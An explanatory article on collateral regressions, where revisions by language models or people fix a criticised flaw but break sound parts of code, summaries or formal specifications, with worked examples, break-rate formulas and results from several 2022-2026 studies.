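# Collateral regressions: when fixing a criticised flaw breaks something else

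## What a collateral regression is and how it is counted

A collateral regression is damage that a revision does to sound parts of a text or program while fixing a criticised flaw. Programmers use the word "regression" for a feature that worked before a change and fails after it. The same thing happens to summaries, essays and answers to exam questions. This has become a practical worry now that language models do much of the revising, often in response to another model's criticism, and often with no person comparing the two versions.

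Suppose an online shop's Python function adds shipping to a price with the line `return price + shipping`. A reviewer points out that the function crashes when an order's shipping fee is missing, and asks for the standard fee of 5 in that case. The programmer adds `shipping = shipping or 5` above the line, which fixes the crash. But `or` treats 0 like a missing value, so customers with free shipping, whose fee was 0, now pay 5.

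A real example in text comes from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), in which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models at OpenAI to write summaries, criticise them and revise them. One task was to summarise the views of the opposing sides in a news article about protests in Washington. The model's summary reported that the local Black Lives Matter chapter had dismissed the mayor's actions as a way "to appease white liberals while ignoring our demands". A critique objected that the summary left out President Trump's views. The revised summary included them but also mistakenly attributed the activists' complaint to Trump, reporting that he too thought the mayor's move was a way to appease white liberals while ignoring their demands. Another critique of the same summary, in almost the same words, led to a revision without this mistake, so the wording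 of the criticism probably didn't cause it.

The *draft* is the output before the revision. A *critique* is a statement, by a person, a model or a tool, that something in the draft is wrong or could be better, and the *target flaw* is the flaw it names. The *reviser* is the person or model that changes the draft in response. A *collateral regression* is something that was sound in the draft and is worse or missing after the revision. In the Trump summary, the revision removed no sentences but made the summary as a whole less accurate. *Over-editing* means changing more than the critique calls for, whether or not the change does harm. Even a small edit can cause a collateral regression, as the one-line shipping fix did.

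### Damage inside an output, and answers that flip

In both examples, the reviser dealt with the target flaw but broke something else in the same output. In other cases, a whole answer changes from right to wrong. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correct its own transcripts of speech without access to the recording. In one draft, the model changed "loss of hair", which was right, to "loss of hearing".

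That draft had no flaw to fix, which is typical of such flips. The critique is mistaken, or is only a request to check again, and the reviser gives up a correct answer. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models science questions, then challenged the answer, asked for verification or agreed with it, without adding any new facts. They call every change from a right answer to a wrong one after such a remark "sycophancy", though the outcome alone doesn't show whether the model gave way to the user or reasoned worse the second time.

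An answer key is enough to count flips, but to count damage inside an output, someone has to check the qualities or functions that the critique did not mention and decide which of them were sound before the revision.

### Why revisions serve to judge critiques

Much of the evidence on collateral regressions comes from research that set out to study critiques. A critique is hard to grade directly, because many different remarks about one draft can be valid. A common shortcut is to check whether the critic correctly judged the draft right or wrong. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people read critiques that an earlier benchmark had graded this way. In 26% of all cases, the verdict was correct but the critique was poor. They instead grade a critique by the answer a model produces when it uses the critique to revise the draft.

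Others have built training on the same idea. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a critic of computer programs when the revised program passed its tests. *EnGRICH* (2026) compares critiques with reference critiques but adds a revision stage, on the ground that the comparison does not fully capture whether a critique gives a reviser anything to act on.

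The result then also depends on the reviser. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested this on writing tasks in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* by changing one role at a time. A judge model that read only the critiques rated those from larger critics higher, but with the same reviser, they improved the texts little more on average than those from smaller critics. Larger revisers, given identical critiques, followed them more closely and improved the texts more. Whether a revision improves the text or causes a collateral regression is therefore only weak evidence of the critique's quality. If the score used in training doesn't reflect the damage, training will reward the critic for harmful revisions as well as useful ones.

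Saunders and colleagues ran an early and influential experiment of this kind. Their models had learned from human demonstrations to revise a summary either with a critique or directly, with only the instruction to improve it. For revisions with a critique, the model wrote several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful. The comparison also included eight summaries written from scratch, of which the model kept the one it rated least open to criticism. The researchers measured the win rate, which is how often the new summary beat the model's original one.

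Both kinds of revision clearly beat the original summaries for large models but made little or no difference for small ones. Critiques seemed to give better results than direct revision only when the model could choose among several critiques, and the authors describe the results as somewhat noisy. Direct revision looked stronger again when there were many attempts to choose from.

After revising a summary, the model compared the new version with the old and could keep the old. When the researchers removed that option, small models did exceptionally badly at revising from critiques. The comparison step had evidently been preventing a good deal of damage from bad revisions, although a win rate cannot show what kind of damage.

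Later work was less encouraging about models that correct themselves. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, found no reliable evidence that models improve their answers on general tasks using feedback they produce by prompting alone. Revision worked when reliable outside feedback was available, such as the results of running code, or when the model had received large-scale training for it. Several of the reviewed studies reported that answers got worse. Understanding how that can happen requires following each draft separately.

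### The four outcomes

Counting collateral regressions means scoring every draft as right or wrong before and after revision, by the same rule, which gives four possible outcomes. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 openly available models to reconsider their own answers without new information. The counts below are for one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,319 school mathematics problems.

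| Draft | After revision | Problems | Effect on the number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 381 | +1 each |
| right | wrong | 44 | −1 each |
| right | right | 186 | none |
| wrong | wrong | 708 | none |

Two rates summarise the table. The *fix rate* is the share of wrong drafts that the revision makes right, here 381 of 1,089, or 35%. The *break rate* is the share of right drafts that the revision makes wrong, here 44 of 230, or 19%. Papers use many names for these two rates. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) credits Yang and colleagues with an early version from 2024, which separated a model's ability to keep right answers from its ability to repair wrong ones.

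The net effect follows from the two rates and one more number. Let *p* be the share of drafts already right, *f* the fix rate and *b* the break rate. Wrong drafts make up a share 1 − *p* of the total, and the reviser fixes a fraction *f* of them, which adds (1 − *p*)*f*. Right drafts make up a share *p*, and the reviser breaks a fraction *b* of them, which takes away *pb*. Hence:

net change = (1 − *p*)*f* − *pb*

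The revision breaks even when the two terms are equal, that is, when

*b* = *f*(1 − *p*)/*p*

Any higher break rate makes the revised set worse than the drafts.

Suppose a reviser with a fix rate of 0.5 and a break rate of 0.1 works on 100 drafts. If 80 drafts are right, it fixes 10 of the 20 wrong ones and breaks 8 of the 80 right ones, for a net gain of 2. If 90 are right, it fixes 5 and breaks 9, for a net loss of 4. The rates are the same in both cases, but in the second there are fewer wrong drafts to fix and more right ones to break. At these rates, fixes and breaks are equal when about 83 of the 100 drafts are right.

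Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that for revision to help overall, the fix rate must be more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times the break rate, where *p* is the share of drafts that are already right. That multiple is 3 when 75% of drafts are right and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a reviser with a break rate above 1 in 19 does more harm than good, even if it repairs every wrong draft. As models write better drafts, a routine second pass needs an ever lower break rate to be worthwhile.

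The share of correct drafts in a test can therefore determine whether a reviser appears to help or harm. Tang and colleagues built part of their benchmark from drafts of which about half were right, a sensible way to get enough cases of both kinds. On 100 drafts split evenly, the reviser from the example would fix 25 and break 5, leaving 20 more drafts right than before. If 90 of the 100 were right at the start, the same reviser would leave 4 fewer right.

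The formula always holds for the drafts that were counted, but it can predict results for other drafts only if the fix rate and break rate stay the same, which they often do not. Reitich had models solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after seeing another model's worked solutions. With a Mistral model's solutions, Llama 3.2 fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers and broke 114 of its 419 right ones. With the roles reversed, the Mistral model fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers and broke 10 of its 173 right ones. A fix rate or break rate therefore describes a particular combination of reviser, input, instructions and tasks.

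The formula also assumes that every draft goes to the reviser. For a system that sends only the drafts it flags as doubtful, *The Calibration Floor* (2026) multiplies the gain by the share of wrong drafts sent and the loss by the share of right drafts sent. In the case with 90 right drafts, suppose a filter sends 80% of the wrong drafts and 20% of the right ones, and the reviser's two rates stay the same. The reviser then fixes 4 drafts and breaks 1.8 on average, for a net gain of about 2 instead of a net loss of 4.

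All-or-nothing scoring has its own weakness, because it doesn't count a regression when the draft was already wrong. In the shipping function, the draft crashed on missing fees and the revision overcharges customers with free shipping, so both are wrong. The regression is recorded as "wrong to wrong" and left out of the break rate. If nobody checks a zero fee, the revision even counts as a fix.

### A share of what?

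The break rate is the share of correct drafts that the reviser makes wrong. Many papers instead report breakages as a share of all drafts, which can be much lower. If 90 of 100 drafts are correct and the reviser breaks 9, the break rate is 10% and the share of all drafts is 9%. If only 20 are correct and it breaks 2, the break rate is still 10%, but the share of all drafts is 2%. The second figure falls because fewer drafts were correct to begin with, even though the reviser is just as likely to break a correct one.

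Even careful papers confuse shares of all problems with shares of the initially right or wrong programs. Xie and colleagues report that a model solved 7.88% of a set of hard programming problems, and 8.36% after criticising and revising its own programs. They also report that 2.30% of the initially wrong programs became right and 1.82% of the initially right ones became wrong. But 7.88 + 2.30 − 1.82 is exactly 8.36, so both figures must be shares of all problems. Revision therefore broke about 23% (1.82/7.88) of the programs that worked and fixed about 2.5% of those that didn't, although repair and damage look nearly balanced in the published figures.

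Xu and colleagues make a similar slip. They state in their introduction that 6.98% of the biology answers the model Qwen3-max initially got right became wrong after feedback, but in their results table 6.98% is the share of all questions. Since 51.16% of the answers were right at the start, the break rate is about 13.6%, nearly double the stated figure.

The unit of counting can also differ. Speech researchers usually report the word error rate, which one wrong word in a long transcript barely changes. On medical dictation, Kudryavtsev and colleagues found no clear change in this rate when the model corrected its drafts without the recording, but the model introduced at least one error into 12.8% of the transcripts that had none. The exact percentage deserves little weight because some of these errors are only spelling differences and few transcripts were error-free to begin with. Their fix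 rate also counts any transcript that ends up with fewer errors, even if some remain, so it cannot be used in the formula above, which requires a fixed draft to be fully right.

### What three common measures leave out

The narrowest measure checks only the target flaw. In the shop example, it would test whether an order without a fee still crashes, and the revision would pass. For text, Kim and colleagues have a judge model score whether the revision improves on the aspect the critique addresses, whether the critique is valid, whether the reviser followed it, and whether the result still fits the original instruction. None of these scores directly measures whether the sound parts of the draft that the critique didn't address survived. The revised Trump summary could do well on all of them because the critique was valid, the reviser acted on it, and the summary still covers the opposing sides.

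A net score has the opposite defect, because it covers all the drafts but lets fixes and breakages cancel out. The Llama model in the table gained 25.5 percentage points but also overturned 19% of its right answers, which a reader couldn't tell from the gain alone. Reitich shows how little such totals establish, using results that Huang and colleagues published for OpenAI's GPT-4. The model's score on 200 mathematics problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its own answers. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so the review could have fixed none and broken eight, fixed all nine and broken 17, or anything in between.

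A score that hardly moves is just as ambiguous. Zhang found that OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after revision, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, but revision had fixed 27 answers and broken 31.

This ambiguity also affects training. When Xu and colleagues rewarded a model only for the correctness of its final answer, the share of questions it corrected rose from 2.78% to 3.89%, but the share it broke rose from 2.68% to 3.72%, so the net gain stayed close to zero. This reward gave the model no incentive to distinguish useful changes from harmful ones. With a reward that treated the four outcomes differently, the model corrected 7.54% of questions and broke 3.33%. Averaging scores for several qualities of one text can also hide a loss, since a two-point gain in completeness outweighs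 a one-point loss in accuracy.

Finally, a person or model can simply choose the better of two versions, which is how Saunders and colleagues measured their refinements. A reader may well prefer the revised Trump summary because it covers a side that the draft left out, either not noticing the false attribution or deciding that it matters less. Either way, only a win for the revision is recorded. Kim and colleagues point out that a text can be fluent but incomplete, or creative but unfaithful, and that a single preference cannot show which quality failed.

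### Regression tests and multi-attribute ratings

For code, the usual remedy is to run two kinds of test. A *target test* fails on the draft and should pass once the target flaw is fixed. A *regression test* passes on the draft and should still pass after the revision. In the shop example, the target test is an order for 20 with no fee specified, which should come to 25. An order for 20 with a fee of 0, which should come to 20, is a regression test. It passes on the draft and fails on the revision, which exposes the damage. But tests cover only the behaviour that their authors thought of, so a reviser can break anything else unnoticed. This limit affects researchers who rerun the existing tests of real software projects.

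Text seldom comes with tests, so evaluators use *multi-attribute ratings*, which score several qualities of an output separately before and after the revision. Saunders and colleagues had people sort critiques into categories that could serve as these qualities: coverage (is anything relevant missing?), accuracy (is anything false?) and coherence (is it clear and well written?). The Trump revision would score higher on coverage and lower on accuracy. In another of their examples, the draft summary of a story that compares people to parallel lines ended by saying that the lines never meet. The critique asked for the part where they cross briefly and drift apart, and the reviser added it directly after that statement. This improved coverage but made the summary contradict itself. Raters catch this kind of damage only if the affected quality is on their list and they read closely enough to notice,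 which is hard when the two versions differ by one sentence.

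## One model reviewing another's code

Programmers who use two coding models often have one write a program and the other check it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which ran in the company's coding tool Codex (below, "Claude" and "Codex"). They used 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection drawn from recent programming contests. A program counts as correct if it passes the problem's hidden tests.

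Each model first solved every problem alone, then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's, giving six conditions. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run any code. It was told to look for bugs, faulty logic, missing edge cases and inefficiencies, and then to output a final program, which could be the original if that was correct. The reviewer therefore both critiqued and revised the draft, but left no written critique. Because both scores start from the same draft, when a program passed before the review and failed after it, the reviewer caused the failure, not an unlucky second attempt by the writer.

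| Writer | Reviewer | Right before | Right after | Fixed | Broken | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 83 (71.6%) | 104 (89.7%) | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 79% | 6.0% |
| Codex | Codex | 83 (71.6%) | 98 (84.5%) | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 64% | 7.2% |
| Claude | Codex | 106 (91.4%) | 96 (82.8%) | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 30% | 12.3% |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 106 (91.4%) | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 30% | 2.8% |

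Both reviewers improved Codex's drafts, but neither improved Claude's. Claude's review of its own drafts raised the cost by 72% without changing the score.

By the break-even formula, Claude could have broken 26 of Codex's 83 right drafts (31%) without a net loss, and it broke 6%. Codex could have broken only 3 of Claude's 106 right drafts (2.8%) without a net loss, but it broke 12.3%. Even if Codex had repaired all ten of Claude's wrong drafts, its 13 breakages would have left a net loss of three.

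The paper's "regression rates" are 11.2% for Codex reviewing Claude and 4.3% for Claude reviewing Codex. They are lower than the break rates in the table because they are shares of all 116 tasks.

### Could the losses be chance?

The researchers used the McNemar test to check whether such differences could be due to chance. It compares two conditions on the same tasks and counts only the tasks where the outcomes differ. When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, 3 outcomes changed for the better and 13 for the worse. If fixes and breakages were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. After adjusting for the number of comparisons in the study, the figure is 4.6%, just under the customary 5% limit. The evidence that review helped Codex's drafts is stronger, with adjusted figures of 0.1% when Claude reviewed them and 2.2% when Codex did.

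The test checks only whether fixes and breakages balance. Claude's review of its own drafts broke three working programs but also fixed three, so its p-value is 1, the highest possible. The test also doesn't settle which order of the two models yields better final programs. The two orders gave different results on 18 tasks, 13 of them in favour of Codex writing and Claude reviewing, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly 10% of the time, before any adjustment.

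### Why the direction mattered

Claude's higher starting score explains some of the contrast. If Codex had fixed 64% of Claude's wrong drafts and broken 7.2% of the right ones, as it did with its own, it would have fixed about 6 of 10 and broken about 8 of 106. That would be a net loss of one or two programs, compared with the gain of 15 on its own drafts.

The actual loss was ten, so the rates must have been worse too. The lower fix rate is not surprising, because the ten problems Claude failed are probably harder than most of the 33 Codex failed. The higher break rate is more interesting, but the difference between 7.2% and 12.3% could easily be chance, since there were only 6 breakages in one group and 13 in the other.

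Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude checks its work more thoroughly while writing, which leaves a reviewer little to find. Claude took 86 seconds per task on average, against 39 for Codex. They also suggest that a reviewer helps mainly when it is stronger than the writer. They acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of which model reviews which from the effect of the gap in starting scores. Separating the two would require drafts from each writer that are correct equally often, on problems of similar difficulty.

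It is also unclear whether a reviewer helps because it is a different model or because it is a better one. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts and counted how many reviewers found. One review by the model that wrote the material plus one by another model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the writing model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model. Song measured only detection, and a reviewer that finds more errors may still do more damage when it revises.

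Having the writer make the revision doesn't guarantee improvement either. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), a reviewer comments on a program and the writer then edits it once. On LiveCodeBench, 77% of programs passed with one reviewer and 75% with two, both within noise of the result without review. These pass rates don't show how many programs the reviews fixed and how many they broke.

### What the reviewers changed

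Xiang and colleagues read some of the programs by hand and describe three breakages. In one, the task was to find the median of a window that slides along a list of numbers. Claude's passing draft kept the window's numbers in a sorted list, where the median is the middle entry. Codex replaced the sorted list with heaps, and the new version failed the hidden tests. Heaps give quick access to the smallest or largest element but need extra bookkeeping to track a median as numbers enter and leave.

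The other two changes were much smaller. Claude, reviewing its own passing solution to another problem, changed how the program accounted for optional digits, which broke the boundary cases. Codex, reviewing its own work, deleted a range check that protected an edge case in a segment tree, a structure that stores summaries of stretches of a list so that a program can query or update a whole stretch quickly. Such a check can easily look redundant to a reader who cannot run the program.

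The researchers conclude from their reading that helpful reviewers edit and harmful ones rewrite, but their own examples don't support this. They say Codex tends to discard the writer's structure and start again when it is unsure, while Claude tends to keep the structure and repair one detail. The idea is plausible, because a rewrite puts every working part of a draft at risk. But two of the three fixes they describe are local edits and one is a rewrite, in which Codex replaced Claude's incorrect method of counting connected components with a different algorithm that passed. The three breakages also consist of two local edits and one rewrite.

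The examples also fit the two models' supposed habits badly. The paper presents the deleted range check as typical of Codex starting over, but that change left the data structure in place. Its example of Claude's careful style is a repair that restored missing values in a segment tree, but according to its table of cases, Codex made that repair on its own draft. The only listed fix by Claude removed formatting marks around a program so that the test system could read it, so at least one of Claude's 26 fixes did not correct the code itself.

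Six hand-picked cases can neither establish nor refute the idea. Xiang and colleagues say they did not measure how often reviewers rewrote. They have released the drafts and the final programs, so anyone could compare them to check whether larger changes broke more.

The instructions may have led either model to make needless changes. The reviewer could return the original, but it had to output a complete program every time and did not have to decide first whether the draft needed changing. It was also looking for inefficiencies, which gave it a reason to alter programs that were already correct. The researchers suggest asking for that decision first and telling the reviewer to keep the writer's structure when in doubt.

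### Finding fault with correct code

A separate decision helps only if the reviewer can recognise a correct program. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested this on more than 700 short Python tasks from the HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs collections, each with one correct and one buggy program. Five models judged whether each program met its written requirement, without running it. The researchers asked for a yes or no alone, a verdict with an explanation, or both of these plus a corrected version of any program the model rejected.

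The table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected in the two larger collections.

| Model | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, with explanation and fix | MBPP, verdict only | MBPP, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
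| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 74.3% |

Asking for an explanation and a fix made every model reject more correct programs than asking for a verdict alone, and the same held on QuixBugs. Asking only for an explanation had mixed effects. Most models also accepted fewer buggy programs when asked for both, so part of the effect was that they became stricter overall. But this gain was small compared with the added rejections of correct programs. On HumanEval, GPT-4o went from accepting 4 buggy programs to accepting none, while its rejections of correct programs rose from 43 to 120.

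Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of these false rejections by the reason the model gave. In almost half (48.2%), the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would expose it. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that the task did not contain, 13.2% on a supposed mistake at a boundary and 11.7% on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. A reviser who acts on one of these false rejections will change how the program behaves, which is riskier than tidying the code.

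These rates probably overstate the problem for current reviewers. The models tested are old, and the task descriptions are short enough to be read in more than one way, so some of the "false" rejections may be defensible.

To reduce false rejections, the researchers ran both the original program and the model's proposed fix whenever a model rejected a program. They kept the original if it passed and the fix failed, which they called an over-repair, or if both passed and behaved alike. Averaged over the five models, false rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, though in most cases slightly more buggy programs were accepted. The filter used the benchmarks' own tests and extra ones that GPT-4o wrote, so a project without good tests could not expect as large an improvement. Jin and Chen do not report the number of over-repairs, so their study does not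 show how often the proposed fixes would break correct code.

### From a false criticism to a broken draft

The break rate depends on how often the reviewer wrongly faults a correct draft and how often the reviser then breaks it. Tanveer (2026) measured both in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, but on mathematics, not code. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad problems and got 52 right. A reviewer accepted or rejected each solution, and Gemini revised each rejected one once.

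When Gemini reviewed its own answers, it rejected 18 of the 52 right ones, or 35%. The open model gpt-oss-20b rejected only one, though 16% of its reviews produced no usable verdict and counted as acceptances. After the 18 false rejections, Gemini kept its answer 15 times and changed it three times. All three changes made the answer wrong because each problem had a single correct number, whereas a program can change and still be right. Self-review had a break rate of only 6% because the writer ignored most of the false rejections. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, the reviewer's program was final, so nobody could ignore a mistaken reviewer.

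Later models that can run tests still find fault with correct code. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, collected changes that ten models had made to open-source Python projects. For each model, they paired 109 wrong changes with correct ones the same model had made for the same request. All ten models then reviewed all the changes without knowing which model had written them, and they could write and run tests. Their verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

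OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rejected 58.4% of the correct changes and 59.6% of the wrong ones, so using it to decide which drafts to revise would be hardly better than picking them at random. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rejected only 7.8% of the correct changes, but it also accepted 77% of the wrong ones. Depending on the reviewer, only 2% to 13% of the test suites the reviewers wrote failed the wrong change and passed its correct counterpart. A reviewer that misunderstands a request is likely to build the same misunderstanding into its tests.

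These rates would probably be lower in everyday use, because every pair comes from a request that the writer had got wrong at least once. This selection affects the comparison between writers less. The three OpenAI models rejected 14% to 34% of their own correct changes but 45% to 61% of other models' correct changes. This difference is consistent with Codex's higher break rate on Claude's drafts and makes chance a slightly less likely explanation for that rate.

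In a separate experiment, Cuadron and Gupta measured what a false criticism does to working code. They told coding models that an external check of their work had failed, when it had passed, and gave them one chance to repair it. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra changed the code unnecessarily in about 99% of these cases, but broke it only 1.4% and 1.7% of the time, respectively.

Those two models still had the conversation in which they had written the code. Repairs did more harm when they began in a fresh conversation. With false alarms on one in ten correct submissions, the five models with complete results broke a passing test in between 3.5% (GPT-6 Astra) and 11.4% (Moonshot AI's Kimi K3) of the needless repairs. Each rate rests on fewer than 20 breakages, so the ranking means little, but both OpenAI models tested in both versions did worse without the earlier conversation.

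Most of these break rates are lower than the 12.3% for Codex reviewing Claude, even though every criticism here was false. The models could run the code, which probably prevented some damage. The alarm also named no flaw, so it did not push them towards a particular wrong change. More specific criticism seems to carry its own risk. After real failures, telling Claude Opus 5.5 which tests had failed, rather than only that there was a failure, raised the share it repaired in one round from 16.8% to 44.5%. It also raised the share of rounds that broke a test of existing behaviour from 7.2% to 12.0%, which Cuadron and Gupta attribute to the model's larger changes.

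## Repairing formal specifications

False criticism seems to cause much of the damage in code review, so a more reliable source of criticism should prevent some of it. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa et al., 2026) tests this idea on formal specifications. A language model translates a problem from English into a specification, which a program called a solver uses to work out the answer. If the model mistranslates the problem, the solver correctly solves a different problem from the one described in English.

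For planning problems, the specification language is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A fixed domain file defines the possible actions, what each requires and what it changes. The model writes the problem file, which lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. Suppose the text is "Blocks b1 and b2 are on the table and your arm is empty. Put b2 on b1." In the notation of *Planetarium* (2024), the collection from which the researchers took their planning problems, the file could be:

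```
(define (problem stack-two)
  (:domain blocksworld)
  (:objects b1 b2)
  (:init (arm-empty) (on-table b1) (on-table b2)
         (clear b1) (clear b2))
  (:goal (and (on b2 b1))))
```

The planner reports an error if the model forgets to declare b2, but if the model writes `(on b1 b2)` in the last line, the file is still valid and the planner builds the tower upside down without warning. Most failures were silent like this. When Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 translated the planning problems, all 187 wrong files ran, as did 88% of 1,088 wrong translations into logic.

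### Two ways to find the faults

The comparison method, self-review, passes on the solver's error message if the draft does not run. If the draft runs, self-review prompts the model that wrote it to list any modelling errors, then prompts it again to rewrite the draft using that list. The rewrite replaces the draft.

The researchers' own method, DRAGO, finds faults by fixed rules. It first checks the file, for example whether a planning file uses only the predicates in the domain file and only declared objects. It then runs extra solver queries. In logic, these test whether the premises contradict each other and whether the conclusion follows from them. In planning, they test whether each goal condition could be reached if no action ever undid anything, since a goal that fails this test is impossible. If a constraint problem, such as a staff roster, has no solution, DRAGO removes one block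 of constraints at a time to locate the conflict. Finally, it compares the file with a few features of the English text, such as the number of objects mentioned.

Each finding includes the fault, its location, the evidence and a suggested repair. If there are no findings, or only weak hints such as a name in the text that is missing from the file, the draft stays as it is. Otherwise the model rewrites it with the findings as guidance.

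DRAGO then checks the rewrite against the same rules and keeps it only if it runs, has fewer serious faults and did not remove faults by making the problem easier. For example, a rewritten planning file must not drop goal conditions. In logic, a rewrite that changes an open conclusion to a definite one usually needs support from a second translation made from scratch.

If the text above had mentioned three blocks, the count would have triggered a repair. The upside-down goal would not have triggered one, because both towers are possible and every name is valid.

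### Repairs and breakages

The researchers gave each method one round of revision with four models: the two from Anthropic, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder 30B. Across all the logic and planning runs, self-review broke 1,006 of 8,559 correct drafts (11.8%) and DRAGO broke 110 of 8,528 (1.3%). These totals exclude the constraint problems because the records do not show which of those drafts were correct.

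The table breaks down some of these results. FOLIO contains logic problems written by people, and ProverQA-hard contains generated ones that need longer chains of reasoning. The counts combine repeated runs on the same problems.

| Problems | Model | Self-review fixed | Self-review broke | DRAGO fixed | DRAGO broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | Gemma | 55 of 151 | 47 of 859 | 34 of 151 | 8 of 859 |
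| FOLIO | Qwen | 135 of 395 | 107 of 615 | 61 of 395 | 21 of 615 |
| ProverQA-hard | Gemma | 35 of 373 | 49 of 1,127 | 130 of 373 | 2 of 1,127 |
| ProverQA-hard | Qwen | 119 of 588 | 134 of 912 | 128 of 588 | 8 of 912 |
| Planning | all four | 159 of 1,299 | 254 of 1,101 | 104 of 1,299 | 12 of 1,101 |

In planning, self-review broke 23% of the correct drafts, while DRAGO broke about 1%. But self-review also fixed more of the incorrect drafts, as it did on FOLIO with both models in the table. DRAGO's better totals there came entirely from breaking fewer correct drafts. On ProverQA-hard, DRAGO also fixed more incorrect drafts than self-review did.

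Haiku's results differ between the two logic collections in the same way. Self-review broke 7.7% of its correct drafts on FOLIO and 9.4% on ProverQA-hard, while DRAGO broke 1.3% and 1.2%. The two methods fixed similar shares of all drafts on FOLIO (12.7% for self-review and 13.2% for DRAGO), but on ProverQA-hard self-review fixed 4.1% and DRAGO fixed 13.1%.

The fix rates in planning would be higher if the test questions had been sound. In 58 of the 300 problems, faulty templates garbled the robots' positions and reversed the tile layout, so no method could get them right.

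The logic figures probably understate the damage. A logic translation counts as right if the solver reaches the correct verdict on one conclusion, even if the revision distorted a premise that this conclusion does not need. In planning, the whole file has to match the reference in meaning, which may be one reason self-review had a higher break rate there.

### What protected the sound drafts

The same model writes and rewrites the specification in both methods, so they differ mainly in the source of the criticism and the use of the gate. The comparison is not perfectly even, because DRAGO can try up to three rewrites per round in planning. To separate the effects of the criticism and the gate, the researchers added the gate to self-review and removed it from DRAGO, though they report only the effect on accuracy. Adding the gate raised self-review's accuracy by 1.1 percentage points on average,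 but self-review still trailed DRAGO in 16 of 20 combinations of model and collection. Removing the gate lowered DRAGO's accuracy by 5.1 points in logic, 1.8 on constraint problems and 0.9 in planning.

Vaccarino and colleagues conclude that the diagnosis repairs wrong drafts and the gate protects right ones. The logic results fit this conclusion well. DRAGO's rules found a serious fault in 42.6% of the Anthropic models' right drafts, which is still many false alarms, though fewer than self-review's 90.6%. The gate then rejected 94.6% of the rewrites that would have broken a right answer. On ProverQA-hard, Haiku with DRAGO scored 77.0% without the gate, no better than its drafts, and 89.4% with it.

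The pattern looks different in planning, where Sonnet's drafts were right 79.7% of the time. Self-review lowered this to 70.0%, or to 75.0% with the gate, while DRAGO without the gate left it at 79.7%. The correct drafts probably stayed correct under DRAGO because the rules gave the model little reason to change them.

In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) tested criticism alone more cleanly by varying only the test report that came with a program. They took a correct Python function for each of 27 tasks and had the model Qwen2.5-14B revise it five times with each kind of report. The model could return the code unchanged. With an up-to-date report, it broke the function in 4 of 135 attempts (3%). With a failure report left over from an earlier, wrong version, it did so in 34 of 135 (25%), a gap of 22 points (95% interval 9 to 37). In a related experiment, a revision corrected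 a function that shifted letters by 12 places instead of 4, but the old report then led the model to put the 12 back.

These breakages were far more common than those Cuadron and Gupta saw after false alarms. Cuadron and Gupta used much stronger models, but their alarms also gave no details, while the outdated reports listed concrete failures.

Gao and colleagues gave a smaller Qwen model only current reports and accepted only programs that passed extra tests. With these safeguards, no correct program broke, but the model repaired fewer wrong ones.

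### Tasks without a checker

DRAGO's rules could not carry over directly to an essay because they need a language with a fixed grammar and a solver. The researchers also had to write a separate set for each of the three languages by studying typical failures. Even in these languages, the rules miss omissions. In one FOLIO problem, there are six types of wild turkey, and Tom is a wild turkey but not one of the first five types, so he must be the sixth. The model's translation included that each type is a wild turkey but left out that every wild turkey belongs to one of the six types, so the solver could not reach the conclusion. No rule caught the omission. A rewrite that drops a necessary statement could pass the gate for the same reason.

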